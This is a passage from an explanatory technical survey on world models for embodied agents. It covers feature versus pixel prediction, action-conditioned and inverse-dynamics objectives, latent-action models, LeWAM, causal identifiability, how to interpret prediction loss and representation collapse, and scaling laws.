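These comparisons all favour feature prediction over pixel prediction, but VideoMAEv2 is only one way to predict pixels. It fills in hidden patches with a single best guess, which tends to cause the blurring described in the previous section. Li and colleagues instead trained a model, NExT-Vid, to generate the next frame. An encoder summarises the past frames, a predictor turns the summary into a forecast, and a small generative network produces a compressed version of the next frame from the forecast. Because this network can represent several possible futures, the encoder doesn't have to provide features for predicting their average.

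The table gives the accuracy that Li and colleagues list for a light attentive probe on frozen features. Kinetics-400 contains videos of everyday actions, and ImageNet contains photographs. Classification in the last two datasets depends most on motion.

| Model | Parameters | Kinetics-400 | ImageNet | Something-Something v2 | Diving48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Vid | 1.1 billion | 83.1 | 81.4 | 69.5 | 87.2 |
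| VideoMAEv2 | 1.1 billion | 71.2 | 71.4 | 61.2 | – |
| V-JEPA | 0.63 billion | 82.0 | 75.9 | 71.4 | 87.9 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 86.6 | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.1 |

NExT-Vid beats VideoMAEv2 by at least eight points on every dataset where both were tested. It also beats the original V-JEPA on everyday actions and photographs, but not on motion. V-JEPA 2 scores highest on all four datasets. So feature prediction still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the comparison with VideoMAEv2 suggests.

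NExT-Vid combines a generative loss with a second loss that pulls each forecast towards the features of a slowly updated encoder, much as V-JEPA does. In shorter training runs, the model reached 61.1% on Something-Something v2 with the generative loss alone and 63.8% with the full design. On ImageNet, the generative loss alone did better, with 76.8% against 75.1%. Generating raw pixels instead of compressed frames lowered accuracy by less than two points on either benchmark. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on predicting features.

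How useful the representations are depends on making the prediction hard. Li and colleagues normally hide parts of the past frames from the encoder. When they showed it the full frames, accuracy in a simplified version of the model fell from 58.7% to 14.7% on Something-Something v2 and from 75.0% to 31.0% on ImageNet. When nothing is hidden, the model can copy most of the last frame.

Li and colleagues tested only classification, so it isn't known whether a planner could use NExT-Vid's features or how much a dirty camera would degrade them. The planning test by Alrasheed and colleagues doesn't answer these questions for generative models either, because the only pixel-prediction model it included was VideoMAEv2, which has the lowest Something-Something v2 score of the video-trained generative models for which Li and colleagues list one.

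## Predicting actions as well as observations

The encoders in the last comparison learned from video alone, but an agent's own recordings also contain its actions. Three of the four prediction tasks in the first section use those actions, and each leads the encoder to keep different information.

### What the agent causes and what happens anyway

Suppose a robot's gripper opens or closes at each step depending only on the latest command, and the recorded commands are random. The present frame gives no information about whether the gripper will be open in the next one, so a model that predicts without actions gains nothing by encoding the gripper. If the model also receives the command, it can predict the gripper's next state perfectly, and encoding the gripper adds one bit of shared information per step.

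In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built this case into Catcher, a small game in which a paddle moves sideways to catch falling fruit. In a second version, the paddle is a gripper that must be open when the fruit arrives. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained agents with reinforcement learning on the resulting representations. The table gives the three objectives they compared, where $Z$ is the representation and $A$ is the action.

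| Task | Information maximised | What the encoder can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state | $I(Z_{t+1};\, Z_t)$ | the gripper |
| Predict the next state, given the action | $I(Z_{t+1};\, Z_t, A_t)$ | unpredictable noise |
| Infer the action from before and after | $I(A_t;\, Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t)$ | the fruit |

When the representation was learned without the action as an input, a probe could tell an open gripper from a closed one with only about chance accuracy. The best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. With the action as an input, the representation worked at least as well as learning from reward alone in both versions of the game.

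Rakelly and colleagues also prove that a representation that maximises the middle quantity is sufficient for the best behaviour under any reward that depends only on the state. In Pendharkar's experiment with the light or dark patch, the reward also depended on whether the action matched the patch, and nothing in the next frame recorded the match. A predictor could therefore lose the patch without contradicting the theorem.

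Temporal Action-Driven Contrastive learning (TACO), from Zheng (2025), in *Towards Generalist Embodied Agents via Representation Learning*, extends the same objective to several steps. It learns a code $u$ for each action and trains the network to pick out the true later frame from a batch, given the present frame and the next $K$ actions:

$$\max\ I\left(z_{t+K};\ z_t, u_t, \dots, u_{t+K-1}\right)$$

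Adding TACO to a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the average score on nine hard control tasks by 40% after a million steps. The agent was also learning from reward, so the result doesn't show how good the features would be without reward. Premier-TACO, a later version for pre-training, takes its negative example from a time step close to the correct one. Stooke and colleagues had used a similar method when their Breakout encoder ignored the ball.

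### An object that matters but can't be moved yet

*Sensorimotor World Models* adds an inverse-dynamics term to the ordinary prediction loss:

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the inverse model, which infers the action from two successive representations. If the encoder collapsed, $h$ would get the same input every time and could only predict the average action, so its error would equal the variance of the actions. Any lower error requires representations that differ, which is enough to prevent complete collapse without a Gaussian target or a frozen encoder.

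The same loss determines what the encoder leaves out. In one experiment, the images contained a dot that the actions moved and another that wandered at random. The representation had 64 dimensions, but nearly all its variation lay in two directions, which matches the two coordinates of the controlled dot. Encoding the other dot would have raised the forward error without helping to infer the action. In another test, a triangle rotated in ways the actions didn't control, and a decoder trained on the representation drew it as a blob averaged over all its angles.

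*Sensorimotor World Models* treats this filtering as an advantage, but in Catcher it loses information the agent needs. The player never controls the fruit, so the paddle's movement is enough to infer the action. An encoder trained on inverse dynamics recorded the fruit's position poorly, and agents that used it learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. A longer gap between the two frames wouldn't help, because the player's actions never affect the fruit's fall. Rakelly and colleagues compare the fruit to a traffic light, whose colour a waiting car can't change. They also prove that requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward doesn't always solve the problem, since two states can have the same immediate reward but require different actions.

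The block in Push-T is an intermediate case, because the agent can move it only after reaching it. Until then, the disc's displacement reveals the action and the block is irrelevant to the inverse loss. The probes in *Sensorimotor World Models* suggest that the encoder still represents the block after training, but less accurately. A linear probe explained 95% of the variance in the block's position, compared with 97% for the same architecture with the Gaussian regulariser. For the block's angle, a linear probe explained 66%, compared with 93%, and a neural-network probe explained 88%, compared with 99%. The recordings contain plenty of pushing, during which the block's motion is further evidence about the action. If the disc had never touched the block, the inverse loss would not have trained the encoder to represent it.

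On the usual planning tests, the inverse-dynamics model still did about as well as the other model on Push-T and better on OGBench-Cube, where it succeeded 84% of the time, against 59% for the other model. Those tasks depend almost entirely on things the agent can move, so this bias should help there.

What counts as controllable can also change within a task. *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) split a robot's representation into a large part for the scene and a small part for the agent. A recurrent network updated only the agent part, using the planned actions, and a decoder predicted the future frame from the updated agent part and the old scene part. When the robot picked up a hammer, the predicted hammer moved with the arm, because its motion now followed from the actions. A door the robot was opening stayed almost still in the predictions, because its movement was not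 consistently related to the robot's across episodes. When added as an extra loss alongside reward, the method improved a standard algorithm on 21 of 26 tasks and made none worse. It relied on an initial period of random movement, because an agent already pursuing rewards doesn't move in enough different ways to learn what it controls.

### Predicting the demonstrator's next action

In behaviour cloning, with a policy $\pi$ that assigns a probability to every possible next action, the loss over $N$ recorded steps is

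$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

A feature lowers this loss only if it helps predict what the demonstrator did. With a competent Catcher player, an encoder trained this way would keep the fruit, because the player moves towards it. It could drop anything the player ignored, including objects the player could have moved. The features kept by an encoder trained on inverse dynamics depend instead on what the actions change.

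How the policy represents actions also affects what the encoder keeps. Suppose the demonstrator goes straight when the way is clear and passes an obstacle on the left or right equally often, and the steering command is −1 for left, 0 for straight and +1 for right. The average command is 0 in both situations, so a policy trained with squared error to output one action can minimize its loss without information about the obstacle. A policy that models the whole distribution of commands needs that information, because the command is always 0 when the way is clear and never 0 when there is an obstacle.

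Fu, Siebert and colleagues compared two kinds of policy in LeWAM, the model that both predicts and proposes actions, with the Gaussian regulariser switched off. One policy learned a distribution over actions, and the other learned a single best action. On Push-T, a linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the block's state with the first policy and 66% with the second. In a separate maze, where half the demonstrations went through an upper door and half through a lower one, the first policy used both doors, while the second mostly took the lower door and sometimes hit the wall.

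Modelling the distribution preserves the demonstrator's habits, including bad ones. If every demonstrator approaches the block from the left, the policy has no examples of what to do when that side is blocked. Careful demonstrations also give a policy few mistakes to learn to recover from. For example, the data for LeWAM's real-robot tests came from one skilled operator, who recorded only successful attempts and made no deliberate exploratory movements.

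### Labelling video with an inverse model

Cloning needs recorded actions, and most video has none. A Minecraft video shows the effects of the player's key presses but not the keys. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) addressed this with a recipe that *Pixels to Play* (2025) outlines:

1. Collect a modest number of recordings that include the player's actions.
2. Train an inverse model on them to infer each action from the surrounding frames.
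3. Run this model over a much larger collection of online videos, and store its guesses as labels.
4. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on the labelled videos, giving it only the frames up to the present.

The recipe works because inferring a past action is easier than predicting a future one. A few frames show whether a player jumped, but predicting a jump requires guessing the player's plans. A small labelled set can therefore be enough to train the inverse model, which then labels the many examples that cloning needs. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) describes another way to combine the two kinds of data. A video model predicts what should happen next, and the inverse model infers the action that would bring it about.

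Labelling has since spread beyond Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) trains one inverse model to label YouTube videos of many games, without first removing menus and map screens. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) finds each click, drag, scroll and stretch of typing in screen recordings to produce training data for agents that operate computers.

Robots need an extra step because human and robot hands don't take the same commands. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns a video of a person into a synthetic video of a robot, then uses an inverse model to infer the robot's joint commands. The inverse model estimated wrist positions less accurately than a reconstruction of the person's hand did, so the researchers corrected the wrist positions and kept the inferred finger joints.

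Such errors carry over to the policy, which is trained on the labels as if they were correct. Inverse models also cannot recover actions that had no visible effect.

### Inferring actions from video alone

Latent-action models learn their own codes for actions from video without any action labels. An inverse model produces a short code $z$ from two frames, and a forward model has to reproduce the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

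$$z = \psi_{\text{inv}}(o, o'), \qquad \hat o' = \psi_{\text{fwd}}(o, z), \qquad L = \lVert o' - \hat o' \rVert^2$$

The code has to be small, or the inverse model could copy the later frame into it. Many systems choose the code from a fixed list. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual next steps. The inverse model assigns a code to every transition in the videos, and a policy learns to predict these codes by behaviour cloning. A decoder is then trained on a small labelled set to turn codes into real commands, so the method reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it.

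This loss has no term for actions, however, so the best code describes whatever changes most between frames. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear version in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* and connected it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in data. Suppose the agent's actions cause changes with variance 1, people walking in the background cause independent changes with variance 4, and the code is a single number. Encoding the action leaves an error of 4 and encoding the background leaves an error of 1, so the code with the lowest loss contains nothing about the action.

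*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a linear model with sufficiently varied background changes, every code that minimises the loss contains information about the later frame's background. The forward model needs that information and can get it only from the code.

They also tested LAPA, an existing latent-action model, on pairs of videos that show different robots making the same movement. They computed the code from a frame of one robot and the following frame of the other, then asked the forward model to continue the first video. The prediction resembled the second robot, whereas a code that described only the movement should have kept the first robot in the picture. Measured against the first robot's true next frame, the prediction was 7.3 decibels less accurate than an ordinary one, which means its squared error was more than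 five times as large. Measured against the second robot's frame, it was only 1.9 decibels less accurate than an ordinary prediction for that robot.

*Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) traces the problem to the prediction target. The researchers rendered simulated scenes with and without moving distractions. The distractions ruined the codes with every visual encoder they used. When the researchers kept the distractions in the input but trained the forward model to predict the clean next frame, the codes became as good as those learned without distractions.

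Real video has no clean copy, so practical methods approximate one. Lee and colleagues analyse several options. A model can infer the code from one version of a movement and use it to predict another version with a different background or viewpoint, so that only the shared movement helps with the prediction. It can also learn to predict a few true action labels, or optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves. In their experiments, these additions made the codes more consistent and improved control in simulated scenes with distractions.

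By 2025 latent actions had become the usual way to use unlabelled video in robotics, according to *Pixels to Play*. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) is typical of current practice. It learns codes from mixed videos with frames about a second apart, using DINOv2 features and the task instruction instead of raw pixels. Lee and colleagues found that codes learned from DINOv2 features focus more on the robot and the objects it handles. When a video has a busy background, the codes still seem to need help such as DINOv2 features or task instructions before they correspond to actions.

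### LeWAM: learning to predict and to act together

LeWAM, released in October 2026, trains one encoder on next-state prediction and behaviour cloning at the same time. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{dyn}} + L_{\text{act}} + 0.04\,L_{\text{sig}}$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the representation five steps ahead, given the recorded actions. The last term is the Gaussian regulariser from LeWorldModel. The middle term trains the policy by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. The program mixes a recorded run of ten actions $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $(1-s)\varepsilon + sA$, for a random $s$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to output the direction from noise to actions, $A - \varepsilon$. To act, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in small steps. The policy branch can't access the recorded actions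 that the prediction branch receives, because it could copy them.

To make a plan, the policy proposes some actions, the predictor predicts the resulting state, and the policy continues from there until the plan is long enough. The planner generates a group of candidate plans this way, improves each with five steps of gradient descent on the predicted distance to the goal, and picks the best. On Push-T, using more than eight candidates didn't consistently help, whereas the standard search for LeWorldModel evaluates up to 9,000.

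The earlier figures for contact-rich tasks, 28.6% and 89.7%, are for LeWorldModel's random search and LeWAM respectively. Contact makes random search difficult because most random plans never touch the object and so leave it equally far from the goal. Part of LeWorldModel's score is also luck. On a tool-hanging task, random actions succeeded 26.0% of the time, LeWorldModel 35.4% and LeWAM 94.7%.

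With goals 100 steps away, LeWAM averaged 46.2% success across four tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel, but the gain varied widely by task. Success rose from 4% to 82% on Cube, from 3% to 43% on Push-T, and from 36% to 56% on Scene, which combines a cube with a drawer, a window and buttons. On a button puzzle, it rose only from 1% to 3%.

Most of LeWAM's success comes from the cloned policy. On the same four tasks with goals 25 steps away, the policy alone succeeded 86.7% of the time, and planning raised this to 91.5%. The comparison with LeWorldModel is therefore mainly between a system that learned how demonstrators act and one that must search for actions. A policy on frozen DINOv2 features reached only 79.0%, so training the encoder along with the policy helped.

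To test the predictor separately, Fu and colleagues removed the policy and planned by random search. This had a higher success rate than LeWorldModel on Cube (86.0% against 63.8%) but a lower one on Push-T (84.0% against 92.4%). The probe results are also mixed. The table gives the share of variance that a linear probe explains, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Objects, LeWorldModel | Objects, LeWAM | Robot or disc, LeWorldModel | Robot or disc, LeWAM |
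|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cube | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Scene | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Puzzle | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

LeWAM represents the agent's body better than the other model on every task, but represents objects better on only one. This fits the idea that predicting actions makes the encoder capture more information about the agent. However, the two models also have different encoder designs, so the action loss may not be the only cause.

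LeWAM's advantage is also smaller against other cloned policies. In real-robot trials, it succeeded 33.3% of the time on average, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy and 28.9% for $\pi_{0.5}$, a much larger model that takes language instructions.

### When actions identify causes

Even a very accurate predictor can be wrong about causes, because it learns what tends to follow an action in the data, which may differ from what the action causes. For example, a driver may brake after noticing a pedestrian who is still outside the dashboard camera's view. In the recordings, pedestrians often appear just after the car brakes, so a model that receives the braking command predicts them well. A planner using that model could then treat not braking as a way to keep pedestrians away.

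Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, ask when a JEPA that receives actions recovers the variables that really drive a scene. They assume a world with $d$ hidden variables, each of which depends on some of the previous variables, the action and its own independent noise. Their general objective rewards accurate prediction and a spread-out representation:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\right] - \lambda H(z_t)$$

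Here $H$ is entropy, which is high when the representations are well spread out. The predictor treats the components of $z_t$ as independent given the previous state and the action. Liu and colleagues prove that at the minimum of this loss, each component of the representation corresponds to exactly one true variable, possibly stretched and in a different order. This is stronger than the theorem by Klindt and colleagues, which left the variables mixed by an unknown rotation.

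The proof needs frames that reveal the whole state, and actions that change the variables' behaviour in enough different ways. A small example shows how actions can rule out a rotation. Let two variables $x$ and $y$ have independent Gaussian noise, and let the encoder mix them into $u = (x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x-y)/\sqrt2$. The covariance of the noise in the mixed components is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u, v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) - \mathrm{Var}(y)}{2}$$

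If $x$ and $y$ both have variance 1 under every action, the covariance of $u$ and $v$ is zero, and the loss can't distinguish them from the true variables. If some action raises the variance of $x$ to 4, the covariance becomes 1.5, and a predictor that treats $u$ and $v$ as independent fits the data worse than one that uses $x$ and $y$.

In general, the theorem requires at least $2d+1$ suitable actions at every state, where $d$ is the number of variables. It needs two actions per variable because it uses both the slope and the curvature of each variable's log-probability, plus one baseline action for comparison. Push-T has five variables, so it needs at least 11 actions.

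The requirement fails for the block whenever the disc is too far away to touch it, because no action then affects the block. It always fails for the fruit in Catcher. The entropy term still encourages the encoder to keep information about such objects, but the theorem does not guarantee that they get their own components.

Experiments support the main idea. In simulated systems, Liu and colleagues scored how well single components matched single variables, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. In an OGBench environment, a neural-network probe explained 98.9% of the variance in the state from PLDM's representation, but the matching score was only 0.485, so the representation contained nearly all the information in mixed form. Liu and colleagues' own model, A-JEPA, had higher matching scores than PLDM and LeWorldModel in all four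 visual environments, including Push-T, where the theorem's conditions don't hold.

The researchers also trained the models on videos of three kinds of robot and tested them on two others without further training. After 20 predicted steps, A-JEPA's predictions still explained more than 90% of the variance in its own future representations, while those of LeWorldModel and PLDM had deteriorated much more. This is encouraging evidence that the learned dynamics transfer to new robots, but each model predicted its own features, and nobody tested whether better-separated variables caused the improvement.

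The theorem doesn't solve the problem of the braking driver, because it assumes that the noise in each variable is independent of the action. The driver brakes because of something that will affect the next frame but isn't in the current one. Random actions would remove this dependence, since they can't depend on anything the camera misses. But they would also rarely push the block, so the recordings that are best for separating causes from coincidences may contain few of the events a manipulation task depends on.

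## What a prediction loss measures, and how it is read as progress

Every model described so far learns by lowering a prediction loss, and researchers watch this number to judge whether training is going well. A loss curve shows only the sum of two parts: error from the model's own mistakes, which training can remove, and error from events that nobody could have predicted from the information available, which remains however good the model becomes.

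### The part no model can remove

The split is exact for the log loss, which token-based models minimise. Let $h$ be everything the predictor receives, such as past frames and the action. Let $p(o \mid h)$ be the true probability of the next frame $o$, and $q(o \mid h)$ the probability the model gives it. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 p$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(o \mid h)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(o \mid h)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid h)}{q(o \mid h)}\right]$$

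The first term on the right is the entropy of the next frame. It is the irreducible error, because it doesn't contain $q$ and so no change to the model affects it. The second term is the model's own error, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

Suppose a camera faces a screen that is entirely black (0) or entirely white (1) in each frame, with equal probability and independently of earlier frames. The irreducible error is one bit per frame, the information in a fair coin flip. The table compares models that assign different probabilities to white.

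| Probability given to white | Log loss (bits) | Irreducible | Model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |

Squared error also splits into a constant and a term that depends on the guess, as in the earlier explanation of blurred predictions. For a pixel of this screen, a guess of $x$ has an expected error of $0.25 + (x-0.5)^2$. The best guess is therefore mid-grey, and its error is exactly 0.25 on every frame, whichever colour appears.

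All the pixels of a frame have the same colour, so a model that generates them one at a time has a log loss of one bit for the first pixel and almost zero for the rest. A model that treats the 4,096 pixels of a 64-by-64 screen as independent coin flips has a log loss of 4,096 bits, 4,095 of which are avoidable. Under squared error, however, both models do best by predicting grey, and both score 0.25. The best possible model of television static, in which every pixel is an independent coin flip, also scores 0.25. Squared error therefore doesn't measure whether a model has learned that the pixels change together.

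The irreducible error also depends on what the predictor receives. If the agent controls the switch that sets the screen's colour, giving the model the agent's action as input lowers this error from one bit to zero. A longer memory can also lower it when something has moved out of sight.

A model's loss can fall below the floor on training recordings, because a large network can memorise a thousand recorded flips and bring its training loss close to zero. If it is just as confident on new flips, giving 99% probability to one colour each time, its held-out loss is 3.33 bits, far higher than the loss of a model that learned only the odds.

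### Which losses can be compared

Because part of the loss is irreducible, the size of a fall in loss is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Suppose the random screen fills a fifth of the camera's view and contributes 0.05 to the average squared error, while a robot arm in the rest of the view contributes 0.01 at the start of training. A model that learns everything about the arm lowers the loss by 17%, from 0.06 to 0.05. In a room without the screen, a model that learns half as much about the same arm lowers the loss by 50%, from 0.01 to 0.005.

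Two losses are comparable only when both models predict the same target in the same recordings from the same information. For example, one tokenizer may encode a frame as 256 tokens and another as 540. If the frame holds 1,000 bits of unpredictable information either way, the average loss per token is 3.9 bits with the first tokenizer and 1.9 with the second, although neither model predicts better.

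Prediction loss depends on how far ahead a model predicts, because more can happen in a longer time. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacked several world models of the LeWorldModel type, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. In every environment, each higher level ended with a larger prediction loss. Yet in a maze where a four-legged robot had to reach a distant goal, a three-level stack succeeded 73% of the time and a single level 18%. The higher levels had larger losses because their task was harder, not because they were worse models. They dropped information about the robot's fast leg movements but kept its position.

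Differences in scale are the easiest to overlook. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the squared error by 65,025. Log loss also depends on scale when the target is continuous, because it uses probability per unit. Measuring a position in millimetres instead of metres adds about 10 bits to the loss for every coordinate.

Researchers can remove the effect of scale by dividing the loss by the variance of the target, or by the error of a trivial rule such as repeating the last frame. The ratio shows when a model has barely beaten the trivial rule, but it still includes the irreducible error.

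The target of a feature loss also changes whenever training updates the encoder, because the encoder produces it. In LeWorldModel, the loss after one epoch and the loss after ten are errors in predicting different quantities, even on identical frames. Freezing the encoder keeps the target fixed, so losses can be compared between predictors that share that encoder.

### A falling curve can mean collapse

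*Joint-Embedding Prediction of Masked Point Tubes for Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee and Chen, August 2026) contains unusually complete records of this problem. Its videos are made of moving three-dimensional points and show people performing 20 actions, such as waving and punching. Lee and Chen hid 75% of each video's small space-time regions and trained the model to predict the hidden regions' features from the rest. They then fine-tuned each encoder with labels to recognise the actions. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the target features, averaged over features.

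| Variant | Prediction loss | Spread | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SIGReg | 0.000000 | 0.008 | 89.90 |
| SIGReg weight a tenth as large | 0.000179 | 0.870 | 86.76 |
| Slow target encoder | 0.000452 | 0.388 | 88.50 |
| 65% hidden | 0.001050 | 0.984 | 88.85 |
| Full model | 0.001219 | 0.984 | 94.08 |
| 85% hidden | 0.001401 | 0.985 | 91.99 |
| No positions for hidden regions | 0.002563 | 0.942 | 93.03 |
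| SIGReg weight ten times as large | 0.010965 | 0.992 | 89.55 |
| No gradient through targets | 0.095069 | 0.993 | 79.44 |

Four variants had a lower prediction loss than the full model and four had a higher one, but all eight were less accurate. Anyone choosing by prediction loss would have picked the collapsed model in the top row, whose logged loss was zero to six decimal places.

The collapse happened even though Lee and Chen rescaled every target vector to a standard size. Rescaling stops the vectors from shrinking to nothing, but they can still all become the same vector, so the spread is the better warning sign. It isn't sufficient, though, since the last variant had the largest spread and the lowest accuracy.

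The accuracy figures understate the damage from collapse because fine-tuning changes the whole network, so a collapsed encoder can still learn from the labels. The same network trained on labels alone reaches 90.94%, about a point more than the collapsed one. Each variant was trained only once, on a small dataset, and the gap between the full model and the collapsed one is about a dozen test videos. The order of the middle rows could easily change in a repeat. The combination of zero loss and a spread of 0.008 is much harder to attribute to chance.

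### A rising curve can mean learning

The training records of Zhang and colleagues from October 2026 show the opposite pattern. The prediction loss of their healthy models often rose during the first epochs, then fell and settled well above zero. An untrained encoder gives all frames similar vectors, so even a poor predictor makes small errors. SIGReg then pushes the vectors apart, and the errors grow with the distances between them.

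A small calculation shows how the loss can rise while prediction improves. The squared error for one number in the representation equals its variance times the share of that variance the predictor fails to explain:

| Stage | Standard deviation | Share unexplained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 100% | $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ |
| Later | 1 | 10% | $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ |

The loss has grown tenfold, although the predictor has gone from explaining nothing to explaining 90%. These numbers are invented, and the evidence that the real representations improve as the loss rises is indirect. The SIGReg term drops sharply in those epochs, which means frames are becoming distinguishable, and probes of the finished models recover the robot's position accurately. Zhang and colleagues treat a prediction loss that falls towards zero as the signature of collapse.

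Their total objective, which adds the weighted SIGReg term to the prediction loss, fell throughout training in all four simulated environments. This total is more useful to monitor than the prediction loss alone, but it doesn't reveal the failure described earlier, in which an encoder keeps the background and drops whatever moves. Zhang and colleagues found this failure on DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings in which the scene, lighting and objects change between episodes. Plans made with such a model followed the expert's path no better than keeping the arm still. After the researchers added an inverse-dynamics loss, the same architecture became a strong baseline.

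Another measurement, the share of variance in the representations that lies between episodes rather than within them, gives some warning of this. The share was 75% on DROID and 28% on OGBench-Cube, where the scene hardly changes. A high share suggests that the encoder mostly records which episode a frame comes from.

### When the loss does track quality

The best evidence that a training loss can measure the quality of a representation comes from *LeJEPA*, published in November 2025. Its loss combines the prediction and SIGReg terms with a single weight $\lambda$:

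$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

*LeJEPA* compares many image encoders trained with different learning rates, training lengths and values of $\lambda$. Each encoder was frozen and scored by how accurately a linear probe on it classified images. Ranking the runs by combined loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85%, where 100% means identical orders. The result held across several datasets and architectures. *LeJEPA* contrasts this with recent JEPAs, whose training loss correlates poorly with later accuracy and may not fall steadily.

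The loss used to measure progress has to include the regulariser, SIGReg, because a collapsed representation minimises the prediction term. When the researchers plotted runs by their two loss terms, runs with equal accuracy lay along sloping lines, so a run could make up for slightly worse prediction with a better-spread representation, or the reverse. Accuracy improved towards the corner where both terms were low. A collapsed run lies far from that corner because its SIGReg term is very high.

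Dividing the combined loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$ raised the correlation to nearly 99%. The correction helps because runs with different weights don't measure their loss on the same scale. Suppose two equally good encoders both have a prediction loss of 0.1 and a SIGReg value of 1:

| $\lambda$ | Combined loss | Divided by $\lambda^{0.4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.53 |

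The uncorrected losses make the second encoder look more than twice as bad, while the corrected ones are almost equal.

A correlation this strong would let researchers choose between training runs without any labels. But the exponent 0.4 came from comparing losses with measured accuracy, so using it on new data assumes that it carries over. The runs also covered a wide range of settings, and badly tuned runs tend to have both a high loss and a low accuracy. Including them makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be among a few good candidates.

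It is unclear whether the result applies to visual agents, because it comes from image models trained to match different crops of one photograph. Researchers design these crops so that they usually share the object that the labels name. Successive video frames also share their background, and a task may depend on a small moving object. The combined loss would still detect ordinary collapse in a video model, but the DROID failure suggests that it wouldn't reliably detect when a representation leaves out the robot arm.

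### Scaling laws

Researchers also read the loss as progress on a larger scale, by comparing models of different sizes. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The usual form is a power law with a floor:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Every tenfold increase in $C$ removes the same fraction of the gap between the loss and $E$. Such laws became standard for language models around 2020 because they let a developer estimate the result of an expensive run before paying for it.

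In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) looked for the same regularity in agents. They mainly used 8.6 years of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a fighting game for teams of four. They trained some networks to predict the next frame, given the controller actions, and others to predict the player's next action. Both tasks gave power laws. The researchers then trained a world model of 894 million parameters with ten times the computation used for the fit, and its results agreed well with the law.

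The laws differed on how to use extra computation. The table shows how much larger the best model becomes under each law when computation grows tenfold, calculated from the laws' exponents.

| Task | Input | Exponent | Growth in model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame | 256 tokens per frame | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| Next frame | 540 tokens per frame | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Next action | 540 tokens per frame | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
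| Next action | one vector per frame | 0.66 | 4.6 times |

Changing how the network receives an image reverses the recommendation for action prediction, from mostly adding data to mostly enlarging the model. The coefficients therefore describe the whole training set-up, including its tokenizer, rather than the game.

Pearce and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the tasks to how much feedback each provides. Each step has 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens, so frame prediction trains on 97% of the tokens and action prediction on 3%. They reproduced the effect in tiny networks that predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. When they scored only the last of 16 characters, and only as one of two broad classes, the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) studied how the benefit of more data changes when a self-driving model learns from world modelling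 as well as from sparse action labels. According to its subtitle, world models amplify the scaling law.

#### Driving video

In August 2026, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, fitted scaling laws to models that generate driving video by a method related to diffusion. They trained more than 200 models in 11 sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. With the amount of training fixed, the held-out loss followed

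$$L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041\,N^{-0.2125}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in millions. A model ten times as large removes about 39% of the gap to 0.0595.

They then trained a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times as large as any used to fit the law, and its loss came within 3.6% of the prediction. That accuracy is useful for planning a budget but less impressive as a test of the law, because the predicted drop in loss from the eightfold increase in size was only about 10%.

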